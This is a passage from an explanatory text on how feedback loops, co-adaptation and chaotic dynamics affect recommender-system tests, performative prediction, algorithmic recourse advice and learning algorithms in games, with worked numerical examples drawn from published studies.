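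Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, add that keeping the data separate can mean training and storing two copies of large neural networks, which is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

Separating the data does not remove the feedback loop through creators, because they usually publish the same video to both groups. Randomising by country may capture some of their response, since many creators have a mostly local audience.

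### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

Often a company only needs to know which algorithm is better, not by how much. Li and colleagues worked out when a test with shared data correctly identifies the better one. They represent each recommender as a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns only about the option it chose. Their running example is a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings.

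Suppose one cleaning company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 20% (the success rates in Li and colleagues' simulations). A "greedy" algorithm tries each once, then always recommends the one with the better average rating. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company disappoints its first customer while the bad one pleases its first. The good company then has an average of zero and the bad one's average will always be above zero, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever.

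If a second algorithm keeps trying both companies and shares its ratings, the greedy algorithm soon gets the data it needs to correct the mistake. It also loses less to exploration, because the other algorithm's customers try the bad company instead of its own. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test than the algorithm it depends on. Li and colleagues prove that its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with either of two standard exploring algorithms, but grows in proportion to the number of customers when it runs alone. If the website adopted the greedy algorithm because of the test, it would lose the source of the data that had made the algorithm look good.

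An algorithm can also explore too much, for example by sending customers to the bad company long after its ratings are clear. It will do this with or without another algorithm's data, so the test still ranks it correctly. In general, a test picks the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, but not when it explores too much. Li and colleagues establish this for particular bandit algorithms, but commercial recommenders are much more complicated.

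A company usually doesn't know in advance which case it is in. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average across all users as the company gradually moves people to the algorithm that appears better. If the average gets worse, the company may have chosen the wrong algorithm. This check takes little extra work because many companies already launch changes gradually. However, the stages happen at different times, so a seasonal fall in demand could produce a false warning.

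### A campaign to make people go to sleep

Interference affects the comparison between groups. A recommender can also learn from the test, so that a temporary change has lasting effects. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied such a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one clip.

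Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 untreated ones. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of untreated users. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. Total use in the treated group stayed up to 1% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

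Someone who had watched the clips and read the ranking rule would probably have predicted the opposite. Luo and colleagues attribute the result to *forced exploration*. They think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that those users liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then changed what it showed these users.

The contents of the feeds support this. Across 38 categories, recommendations tended to increase most for categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9% and books' share fell by 2.4%. Viewing of live streams, which the video ranking did not control, hardly changed.

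The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is less certain. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos within each category, or the celebrities may have made people like the platform more, though the live-stream result counts against the latter. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A 93% increase is also a lot to attribute to one short clip, so the result needs replication.

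Treated and untreated users shared the same recommender, so some of what it learned from treated users may have affected the untreated group. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the two groups more alike and their estimates too low. That argument is reasonable for the feedback loop through training data, but it does not address how creators would have responded if the platform had promoted celebrity clips to everyone.

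### Does following recommendations narrow people's choices?

Field experiments rarely last long enough to show how these loops develop over several years, so researchers also simulate them. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates 24 months of shopping, starting from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. The simulated customers shop on the same days as the real ones and buy the same number of items. For each purchase, a customer either picks from 20 recommendations or chooses independently, and the *adoption rate* is the probability of picking a recommendation. The simulation updates the recommender as new purchases come in.

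They measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 if they are concentrated on a few. When they raised the adoption rate from 0 to 1, the average customer's coefficient at the end of the simulation fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. The average customer's purchases therefore became more varied, but for most recommenders, the purchases of all customers together became more concentrated.

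These results are compatible. Suppose one reader buys only crime novels, another only cookbooks and a third only poetry. If a recommender persuades each of them to spend half their budget on the same bestselling biography, each reader's purchases become more varied, but one book now accounts for half of the group's spending.

A second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tracked diversity month by month. It tested eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, running each configuration five times. Individual diversity fell over the 24 months at every adoption rate in both data sets. Customers who followed more recommendations started with more varied purchases, but their diversity declined too. The effect on the whole market depended on the recommender and the data. With one recommender, SpectralCF,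 the final Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. The differences were much smaller on Last.fm.

The researchers attribute the decline in individual diversity to the feedback loop, but diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a customer's options from items that customer has often bought and another 40% from items popular with everyone.

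The measure itself may also contribute to the apparent narrowing, because it counts all of a customer's purchases to date. For example, half of a customer's purchases might always be coffee and the other half things she has never bought before. After one coffee and one bar of soap, her Gini coefficient is 0. After ten coffees and ten other items, all different, it is 0.41, although her habits have not changed. The simulations are therefore better evidence about differences between recommenders than about whether recommendations narrow people's choices over time.

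### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times with real people. Their Music Lab website let 14,341 participants listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds" at random and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded first, which is about the simplest possible recommender.

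When participants could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the website also ranked songs by downloads. The best songs, judged by the choices of participants who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts gave an example in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (New York Times, 2007): "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another.

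A simple model shows how worlds that start out identical can diverge. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads. The first listener is equally likely to pick either song, but the second is twice as likely to pick the first listener's choice as the other song. After many listeners, the shares settle down, and the first song's final share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%. Someone who observed only one world would see a stable winner and might easily assume that it was the better song.

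Luck also makes it hard to measure what a change does to a whole population. Even if a company could run its new algorithm in one complete copy of its market and its old algorithm in another, some of the differences between them would come from luck. Salganik and colleagues could estimate how much luck mattered because they had eight copies. Luck matters most in determining which song or creator succeeds. Totals such as the number of downloads may vary much less between copies.

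### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), which drew on internal documents, reported that the company's points system gave a like 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a significant comment 30. A post with 20 likes and ten long, argumentative comments would therefore have earned 320 points, more than the 200 for a post with 200 likes and no comments.

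According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media existed.

The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, which Facebook's researchers passed on, and parties can have other reasons to become more negative. An ordinary A/B test would have been almost useless for checking it, though, because a party writes one post for all its followers. Treated and untreated users would have seen the same change in tone, so the difference between the groups would have been close to zero however large the change was.

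The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020, and that its data scientists then found users were getting less misinformation and less disturbing content, with no loss of activity. This finding concerns one reaction, not the 2018 change as a whole, and outsiders know of it only through leaked documents.

The best published evidence comes from *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group among about 23,000 consenting Facebook users. That group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. Everyone else on Facebook could still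 see reshares, so parties and publishers had as much reason as before to write posts that people would share.

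## Learning systems that adapt to each other, and explanations that go out of date

An explanation of a learning system describes how it behaves under conditions that other systems and people helped create. In *co-adaptation*, several learning systems adjust to each other, and each changes the conditions the others learn from. An explanation that was accurate when written can therefore become false.

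### Three ways an explanation can expire

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with an income of at least $40,000 and debts of at most $10,000. Most rejected applicants have too much debt. An auditor therefore reports that the model rejects people mainly because of debt, and the lender advises rejected applicants to reduce their debts to $10,000.

*Retraining* can make this advice out of date. If the lender fits the model to newer data and the debt limit falls to $8,000, the advice no longer works.

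*Input shift* can make an explanation out of date without any change to the model. If a rival lender's software learns to attract people with high incomes, most of the remaining applicants may be rejected for low income instead of debt. The auditor's report that rejections are "mainly because of debt" is then wrong. Rereading the model would reveal nothing new, because the report's claim depended partly on who applied.

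An explanation can also go out of date because people read it and act on it, which changes the data the lender will learn from.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes shifts with external causes, such as an ageing population, from those caused by a deployed model. When there are several models, whether a shift counts as external depends on which model is being studied. The loss of high-income applicants was external for one lender, but the other lender's model caused it.

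### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. This *distribution map* covers everything people do in response. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average error ℓ on the data that the previous model produced:

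θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model.

An invented navigation app can show when retraining reaches such a point. The app forecasts how many minutes it will take to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if the forecast is high, so that

actual time = 60 − 0.5 × forecast.

Each day, the app uses the previous day's actual time as its forecast. If it starts at 60, the next forecasts are 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they settle at 40. If drivers reacted strongly enough to raise the 0.5 above 1, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and the forecasts would never settle.

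Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for convergence is

ε < γ / β.

The population's *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings, so a larger γ means the data determine those settings more precisely. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the app with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every day.

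Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition cannot be relaxed in general by constructing cases just outside it where retraining never settles. They also simulated a lender scoring 18,357 people from a real credit data set, who could manipulate three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when manipulation was hard and oscillated when it was easy. A slower method that took one small step per round settled in some cases the theory did not cover. A lender whose system fails the condition may therefore still be safe, but it will often be unable to check because it rarely knows ε.

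An explanation can remain stable and still be wrong. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts a patient will die, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining the model on this outcome confirms the prediction. The explanation "patients like this one die" may never go out of date, even though it is true partly because the hospital uses the model.

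Other systems have no stable model. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff (*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026). In an extreme version, students graduate if and only if they get help, and the cutoff is 50%. If the forecast is above 50%, no one gets help and no one graduates, so the retrained forecast is 0%. Everyone then gets help and graduates, so the next forecast is 100%.

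The school can escape this cycle by forecasting 49% for a random half of its students and 51% for the rest. Half of all the students then graduate, and no other forecast would fit noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture of models exists under very general conditions, however people respond. A model's owner can find one by choosing at random among the successive models produced by any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture no longer needs retraining, but the explanation for why a student got no help is that a random draw decided it.

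### Several models that learn at once

Suppose a second navigation app launches with the same software, attracts new users and has the same influence on traffic. The actual time is now 60 minus half of each forecast. If both apps start at 28, they both forecast 32 the next day and keep alternating between the two. With a third such app, if all three start at 25, they forecast 22.5 the next day, then 26.25, then 20.6, moving further from 24 each time.

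An engineer who tested any one of these apps alone would correctly find that its forecasts settle. But what happens on the bridge depends on the apps' total influence. If the new apps had only taken users from the first, that total would have stayed at 0.5 and the forecasts would still have settled.

The swings also disappear if each app forecasts the average of all crossing times so far, which brings the fourth forecast to 24.06. But these forecasts would take a long time to reflect a lane closure.

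In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved a similar result for learners that adjust gradually, such as hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading. If their adjustments are small enough, they converge to a single stable point, which also minimises their total error. But for any fixed size of adjustment, some markets become chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough, so tiny differences in the starting point soon make forecasts useless. Someone who knew every fund's influence could still calculate the stable point, but the market would never reach it. A single learner with enough influence can cause chaos even without competitors.

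More encouragingly, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) show in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* that several learners can reach a stable equilibrium by repeated retraining, under assumptions they consider mild. This need not be a Nash equilibrium. Each model is the best one for the current data, but its owner might do better by accounting for how the model changes that data.

Farina and Perdomo extend their stable mixtures to several learners. Their guarantee concerns the average over all the models that the learners have used. The latest model may still keep changing, so the guarantee is consistent with the proof of chaos. A regulator interested in average accuracy might find the guarantee useful, but it is much less useful to someone who needs an explanation of today's model to hold next month. Fybish and Susnjak list several methods for reaching stability with many models, but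 warn that the dynamics can still become unstable or chaotic.

### Advice to rejected loan applicants

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice that tells a rejected person what to change to get a different decision. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if at least 80% of similar borrowers repay. Of 1,000 people with three or fewer credit cards, 900 would repay, and of 1,000 people with more cards, 600 would. The lender rejects everyone in the second group and advises them to close cards until they have three. Any one of them who did this would be approved.

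However, closing a card does not make anyone more likely to repay. The lender approves the first people who follow the advice, because its model hasn't changed yet, and 60% of them repay. If *n* people follow it before the lender retrains, the share of borrowers with at most three cards who repay is

(900 + 0.6*n*) / (1,000 + *n*).

This falls below 80% when *n* is above 500. The retrained model then rejects everybody with three cards or fewer, including people who never needed the advice. An applicant cannot tell from the explanation how long it will stay accurate, because that depends on how many others have received it.

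If the lender had instead advised people to pay off debts, and this had made them as reliable as the borrowers it already approved, the share would have stayed at 90% no matter how many people followed the advice.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this difference into a condition. Advice stays valid after refitting if, among people who look the same to the model once some have followed the advice, knowing who followed it does not help to predict who will succeed. The advice about cards does not meet this condition, since 60% of those who followed it repay, compared with 90% of the other borrowers with at most three cards. In the paper's experiments, methods that aimed to change the model's decision often gave advice that refitting made invalid. Advice from a method that aimed to improve the applicant's actual qualification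 stayed valid in a wide range of settings, but this method requires the lender to know what causes what.

The lender can lose too. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of advice and retraining. In their illustration, people who follow the advice are counted as good borrowers in the training data, and the retrained model approves more people like them. The bank then lends to more people, who are less creditworthy on average. Altmeyer and colleagues call this example an exaggerated simplification, but they found shifts large enough to make such advice impractical in some situations.

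Advice can fail even without retraining if places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. The two rejected candidates improve and reapply, but a stronger newcomer also applies, and one of the two is rejected again.

### How much advice survives an update

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often a model update invalidates advice. They trained a model on one data set and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on a changed data set and checked whether it would accept people who had followed the advice exactly. One pair of data sets covered bail decisions in 1978 and 1980, with over 8,000 cases in each. Another was a German credit data set before and after corrections. The table gives results for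 a method that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

| Type of model | Bail: accuracy, old and new | Bail: advice that failed | Credit: accuracy, old and new | Credit: advice that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94%, 95.4% | 98.3% | 71%, 75% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 99%, 99.5% | 0.7% | 73%, 73% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 100%, 99.7% | 0.5% | 74%, 75% | 23.7% |
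| Support vector machine | 81%, 78.9% | 100% | 63%, 69% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99.4% | 91.4% | 68%, 69% | No advice found |
| Large neural network | 99%, 99.6% | 0.1% | 66%, 67% | 0% |

A model's accuracy doesn't indicate whether its advice will fail. On the bail data, logistic regression became slightly more accurate while nearly all its advice failed. The type of model doesn't reliably predict this either, since the support vector machine had the worst result on one data set and tied for the best on the other. A method based on a causal model of the credit data did no better with a random forest, and 96% of its advice failed.

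Nobody in this study acted on the advice, so it measures only the effect of outside changes. König and colleagues' work suggests that some of these figures could be worse if people did act on the advice.

Rawal and colleagues also show that advice requiring the least change tends to be the most fragile, because it takes people just past the model's boundary. For a linear model, they assume that the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution. If the average distance is *m* and the boundary moves by δ against the applicants, the share of advice that fails is 1 − e^(−δ/*m*). A move of a tenth of the average distance invalidates about 10% of the advice, and a move equal to the average invalidates 63%.

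One remedy is to add a safety margin by asking applicants for more than the current model requires. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes a method that looks for advice that would still work after a range of changes to the model. But *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that promising such robustness worsens disparities between groups, and that weaker requirements leave people more options. A safety margin also would not fix the advice about credit cards. If the lender told people to keep only one card, those people would bring their 60% repayment rate to the one-card group instead.

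### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using statistical models of past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the relationships in those data depend on people's rules for making decisions, which take existing policy into account. If the policy changes, people may adopt new rules, and the old relationships may disappear.

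For example, unemployment had often been lower in years when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms could come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, returning unemployment to its old level.

The demand curves of the sellers who ignored their rivals had the same weakness, since they held only while both prices moved together.

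The critique shows that a relationship may fail, but not how soon or by how much. On the bail data, over 99% of the advice from three of the six models still held after a two-year change in the data. Someone who rejects every statistical regularity because people might adapt will discard many that would have lasted.

Lucas proposed building models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. An analyst who knows what the participants want and what limits them can work out how they will respond to a new policy. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, applicants want a lower predicted risk of default, but changing their features is a burden to them. Their best choice is to lower each feature they can manipulate by ε times its weight in the model. If ε is 10 and the lender plans to raise a weight from 0.2 to 0.3, it can predict that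 applicants will lower that feature by 3 instead of 2. Fybish and Susnjak describe methods that estimate such burdens and benefits from people's reactions to earlier models.

This is a good reply to the critique, but objectives and constraints often leave a lot undecided. A bookseller who pays $30 for a book and wants a profit is unlikely to charge less than $30 for long, whatever software its rival adopts. We can't tell from its cost and its aim whether it will charge $45 or $50. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, sellers with identical objectives and software ended at very different prices.

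Constraints can change as well. König and colleagues discuss job applicants whose activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counts as evidence of skill. Tools that generate this activity automatically have made it almost effortless to fake, so an estimate from before those tools of the effort applicants need would now be wrong.

### Measuring the lifetime of an explanation

An analyst could measure how long explanations last much as medical researchers measure patient survival. The analyst would record many explanations with their dates, test each one every month against the system's current behaviour, and note when it first failed. These records would give a curve showing the share of explanations still valid after each month.

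Nobody appears to have published such a curve for a deployed system. Rawal and colleagues' study comes closest, but it compares only two points in time. If advice failed at a constant rate between the two bail data sets, half of it would fail within about four months for logistic regression and within about 300 years for boosted trees. The 300-year figure is absurd because it depends on nothing ever changing faster than it did between 1978 and 1980.

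A lender that kept dated copies of its models and data could also find out why an explanation failed. Running the old model on new applicants would isolate input shift, and running the new model on old applicants would isolate retraining. Reaction is harder to measure. An ordinary A/B test would miss most of it, because applicants with and without the advice would face the same retrained model. The lender would instead have to give advice in some regions but not others, and train a separate model for each.

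## Chaotic dynamics when learning algorithms play against each other

Two learning algorithms can keep changing each other's behaviour forever, even in a game whose payoffs never change. In some games the changes are *chaotic*, meaning they follow an exact rule, but a tiny error in measuring the current state soon makes any forecast unreliable.

### A learning rule for rock-paper-scissors

*Multiplicative weights*, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews for economists, is one of the simplest learning rules. The player gives each action a probability and updates it after every round:

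new probability = old probability × *c*^payoff ÷ total.

The payoff is what the action earned in that round, or would have earned if it had been chosen. Dividing by the total over all actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *c* is greater than 1, and a larger *c* means faster learning.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors use this rule with *c* = 4. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Both start by playing rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and both update their weights using each move's average payoff against the other player's probabilities. Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so its payoff is 0.25 and its weight grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or 1.41. Scissors has a payoff of −0.25, which multiplies its weight by 0.71. Rock has a payoff of 0, so its weight stays the same. Dividing each weight by the total gives both players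 new probabilities of 49% for rock, 34% for paper and 17% for scissors.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| 7 | 8% | 7% | 84% |
| 12 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

When paper becomes common, scissors wins more often, and when scissors then becomes common, rock wins more often. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, but these players are moving further from it.

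The swings grow because each step overshoots. *Replicator dynamics*, which is also a standard model of evolution, is the version with infinitely small steps:

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (payoff of action *i* − average payoff),

where *x*ᵢ is the probability of action *i*. From the same start, the players now go round a closed loop in which each move peaks at exactly 50%. The percentage growth rates of the three moves add up to zero, so the product of their probabilities never changes. Anyone who watched one full cycle could predict all the others.

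### Chaos from a bonus for ties

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, changed only the payoffs for a tie, giving one player a small bonus and taking the same amount from the other. Both players follow replicator dynamics and never forget past payoffs. Without the bonus, every path in the simulations was regular. With a bonus of 0.25, three of the five starting points with published measurements led to chaos, and with a bonus of 0.5, four did.

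In systems of this type, a regular path usually lies arbitrarily close to any chaotic one. Someone who knew both learning rules perfectly but the starting probabilities only approximately might therefore not be able to tell which kind of path the players would follow.

Adding a player can produce chaos, just as adding a bonus can. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary rock-paper-scissors produces no chaos with two players but does when three players each play both of the others.

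### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. An initial difference of *d* grows to about *d*·e^(λ*t*) after *t* rounds. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of *D*, the forecast is useful for

*T* = ln(*D* / *d*) / λ rounds.

With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per round, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1, the forecast horizon is ln(100,000) / 0.1, or about 115 rounds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about 69 rounds. Doubling the original horizon would require measuring it 100,000 times more precisely.

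Exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic. As the fly book's price climbed, a one-dollar gap between two starting prices would also have grown by 26.8% a round. But the prices grew just as fast, so the percentage error would have stayed the same. Probabilities, however, cannot exceed 1, so an error that keeps growing eventually covers the whole range of possible values.

The initial error depends heavily on how much access the forecaster has to the programs. An outsider who sees only the moves would need about 2,200 of them to estimate a probability near one third to within a percentage point, and it would probably have changed by then. Even if it hadn't, an error of one percentage point would limit the forecast to 23 rounds. Someone who could read both programs' stored probabilities to 16 decimal places could forecast about 345 rounds. Someone with an exact copy of both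 programs, including any random numbers they use, could forecast without this limit.

Long-run patterns of play are easier to learn than the exact path of play. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted a model to a small amount of data from the game with a tie bonus of 0.25, and the model visited almost the same set of states as the true system. An analyst can therefore know which mixtures of moves will occur without knowing when.

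### How common chaos is

A single example with a carefully chosen bonus does not show that chaos is common. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, used games with random payoffs to estimate how often it occurs. Their players follow a version of multiplicative weights with forgetting:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1−α) × e^(β × payoff).

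Here α is the rate of forgetting, and β determines how strongly players favour successful actions. If α is zero, this is the rule from the first example, with *c* equal to e^β.

Galla and Farmer (2013) had already studied two-player games of this kind with many actions. As Sanders and colleagues summarise the results, players with short memories and strongly opposed interests settled at a single stable point. Players with long memories cycled or behaved chaotically if their interests were less strongly opposed, and reached one of many stable points if their interests were aligned.

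Sanders and colleagues found that chaos occurs under a wider range of conditions as players are added. In games with many players whose interests conflict, behaviour settles only if α/β, scaled for the size of the game, is above roughly √(e(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players. This threshold is about 5 for ten players and 16 for a hundred. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any amount of forgetting prevents chaos, but with three or more players a small amount may not be enough.

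The formula comes from a calculation for games with infinitely many actions. The simulations that support it had only two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled or begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, even though some runs look chaotic for a long time before settling. They write that separate measurements of Lyapunov exponents, which they chose not to publish, confirmed that most of the complicated behaviour was chaos.

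The random payoffs are a more serious limitation. In a real market, charging $46 usually earns about as much as charging $45, whereas in these games the payoffs of any two actions are unrelated. The results are good evidence that chaos can arise in games that weren't designed to produce it, but not that a typical market is chaotic.

### Games that can imitate almost any system

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that almost any system that changes smoothly over time can be reproduced by replicator dynamics with a suitable table of payoffs. The match can be as close as desired for any finite time, but the table may have to be very large.

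The proof first approximates the system's equations with polynomials. It then introduces extra variables for products of the original ones, which turns the equations into a standard model of competing species. Finally, it converts the species' populations into shares, which become the probabilities in the game.

In their example, a game with 11 actions exactly reproduces the Lorenz system, three equations whose butterfly-shaped path is the best-known picture of chaos. The probability of one action, for instance, is proportional to *x*₁*x*₃/*x*₂, where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the Lorenz variables.

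A general theory of learning in all games would therefore also have to describe almost every smooth system in science. However, the theorem assumes that the payoffs can be chosen freely, so a theory of one class of games, such as auctions, could still succeed.

### An impossibility theorem about equilibrium

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games, no learning rule of a very general kind can guarantee that players eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule that sets the players' next probabilities of choosing each action from their current ones and keeps players at a Nash equilibrium once they are there. It holds even if the rule uses complete knowledge of everyone's payoffs. This challenges a common argument for using the Nash equilibrium as a forecast, which is that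 learners will get there in the end.

Their definition of convergence requires a quantity that always decreases along the players' path until they reach an equilibrium. This quantity must also have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

The counterexample is a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If such a height existed, every possible combination of probabilities would flow downhill into a thin band around the loop. But the band has a hole that the full space of combinations lacks, and a continuous flow cannot create a hole, just as a disc of dough cannot be pressed onto its own rim without tearing.

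This definition is stricter than it sounds. Two other researchers suggested a rule that appears to bring the players to an equilibrium from every starting point, but Milionis and colleagues reply that no height function fits it. Tiny errors could move the players along the loop of equilibria, and the rule would then carry them across the middle again. This could repeat forever. The theorem therefore seems to allow rules that reach equilibrium as long as nothing disturbs the players.

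The game is also unusual, since almost any small change to its payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. A learning rule can then converge by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. But it must first find that equilibrium, which may take exponentially long in large games.

Aiming for approximate equilibria doesn't solve the problem either. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the impossibility to a range of similar games and to errors of up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This extension assumes that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random learning rules. Players who repeatedly jump to random probabilities will eventually come close to an equilibrium, but this could take exponentially long, and nothing would keep them there.

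### What averages guarantee

Although these results make it hard to predict the path of play, they are compatible with strong guarantees about its average. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round by always using the single action that turned out best. A *no-regret* algorithm's regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other players do. Hartline shows that multiplicative weights, with a learning rate suited to the number of rounds *n*, has an expected regret of at most

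2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*),

where *k* is the number of actions and *h* is the range of payoffs. For 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, this is about 0.04 per round.

If all players use no-regret algorithms, the frequencies of their combinations of actions approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over combinations in which no player could earn more on average by switching to one fixed action while the others' actions stayed the same. The result follows almost directly from the definition of regret, which is what a player could have gained by such a switch. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players choose independently.

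The guarantee can be very informative, as it is for the two booksellers who can charge $45 or $50. Whatever the rival charges, a seller earns at least $50 less in a round by charging $50 than by charging $45. If its regret is below $1 a round, it charged $50 in at most 2% of rounds. An observer could predict this limit without knowing anything else about the software. The sellers whose out-of-date estimates repeatedly led them back to $50 must have had high regret.

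In rock-paper-scissors, the guarantee allows a much wider range of play. Two players who each use every move a third of the time satisfy the definition whether they tie every round or choose independently. The guarantee also doesn't constrain the order of play. An average regret of 0.04 per round adds up to about 400 over 10,000 rounds, so the bound alone does not rule out 400 losses in a row. Likewise, in Andrade and colleagues' Lorenz game, regret quickly approaches zero while the players' probabilities keep following a chaotic path.

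Averages can also hide that everyone is worse off. Suppose a share *x* of drivers uses road A, which takes 40*x* minutes, and the rest use road B, which takes 60(1 − *x*) minutes. If 60% use road A, both roads take 24 minutes. If the share alternates between 30% and 90%, it still averages 60%, and each road still averages 24 minutes. But the average driver spends 33 minutes travelling, because most drivers are always on the slower road.

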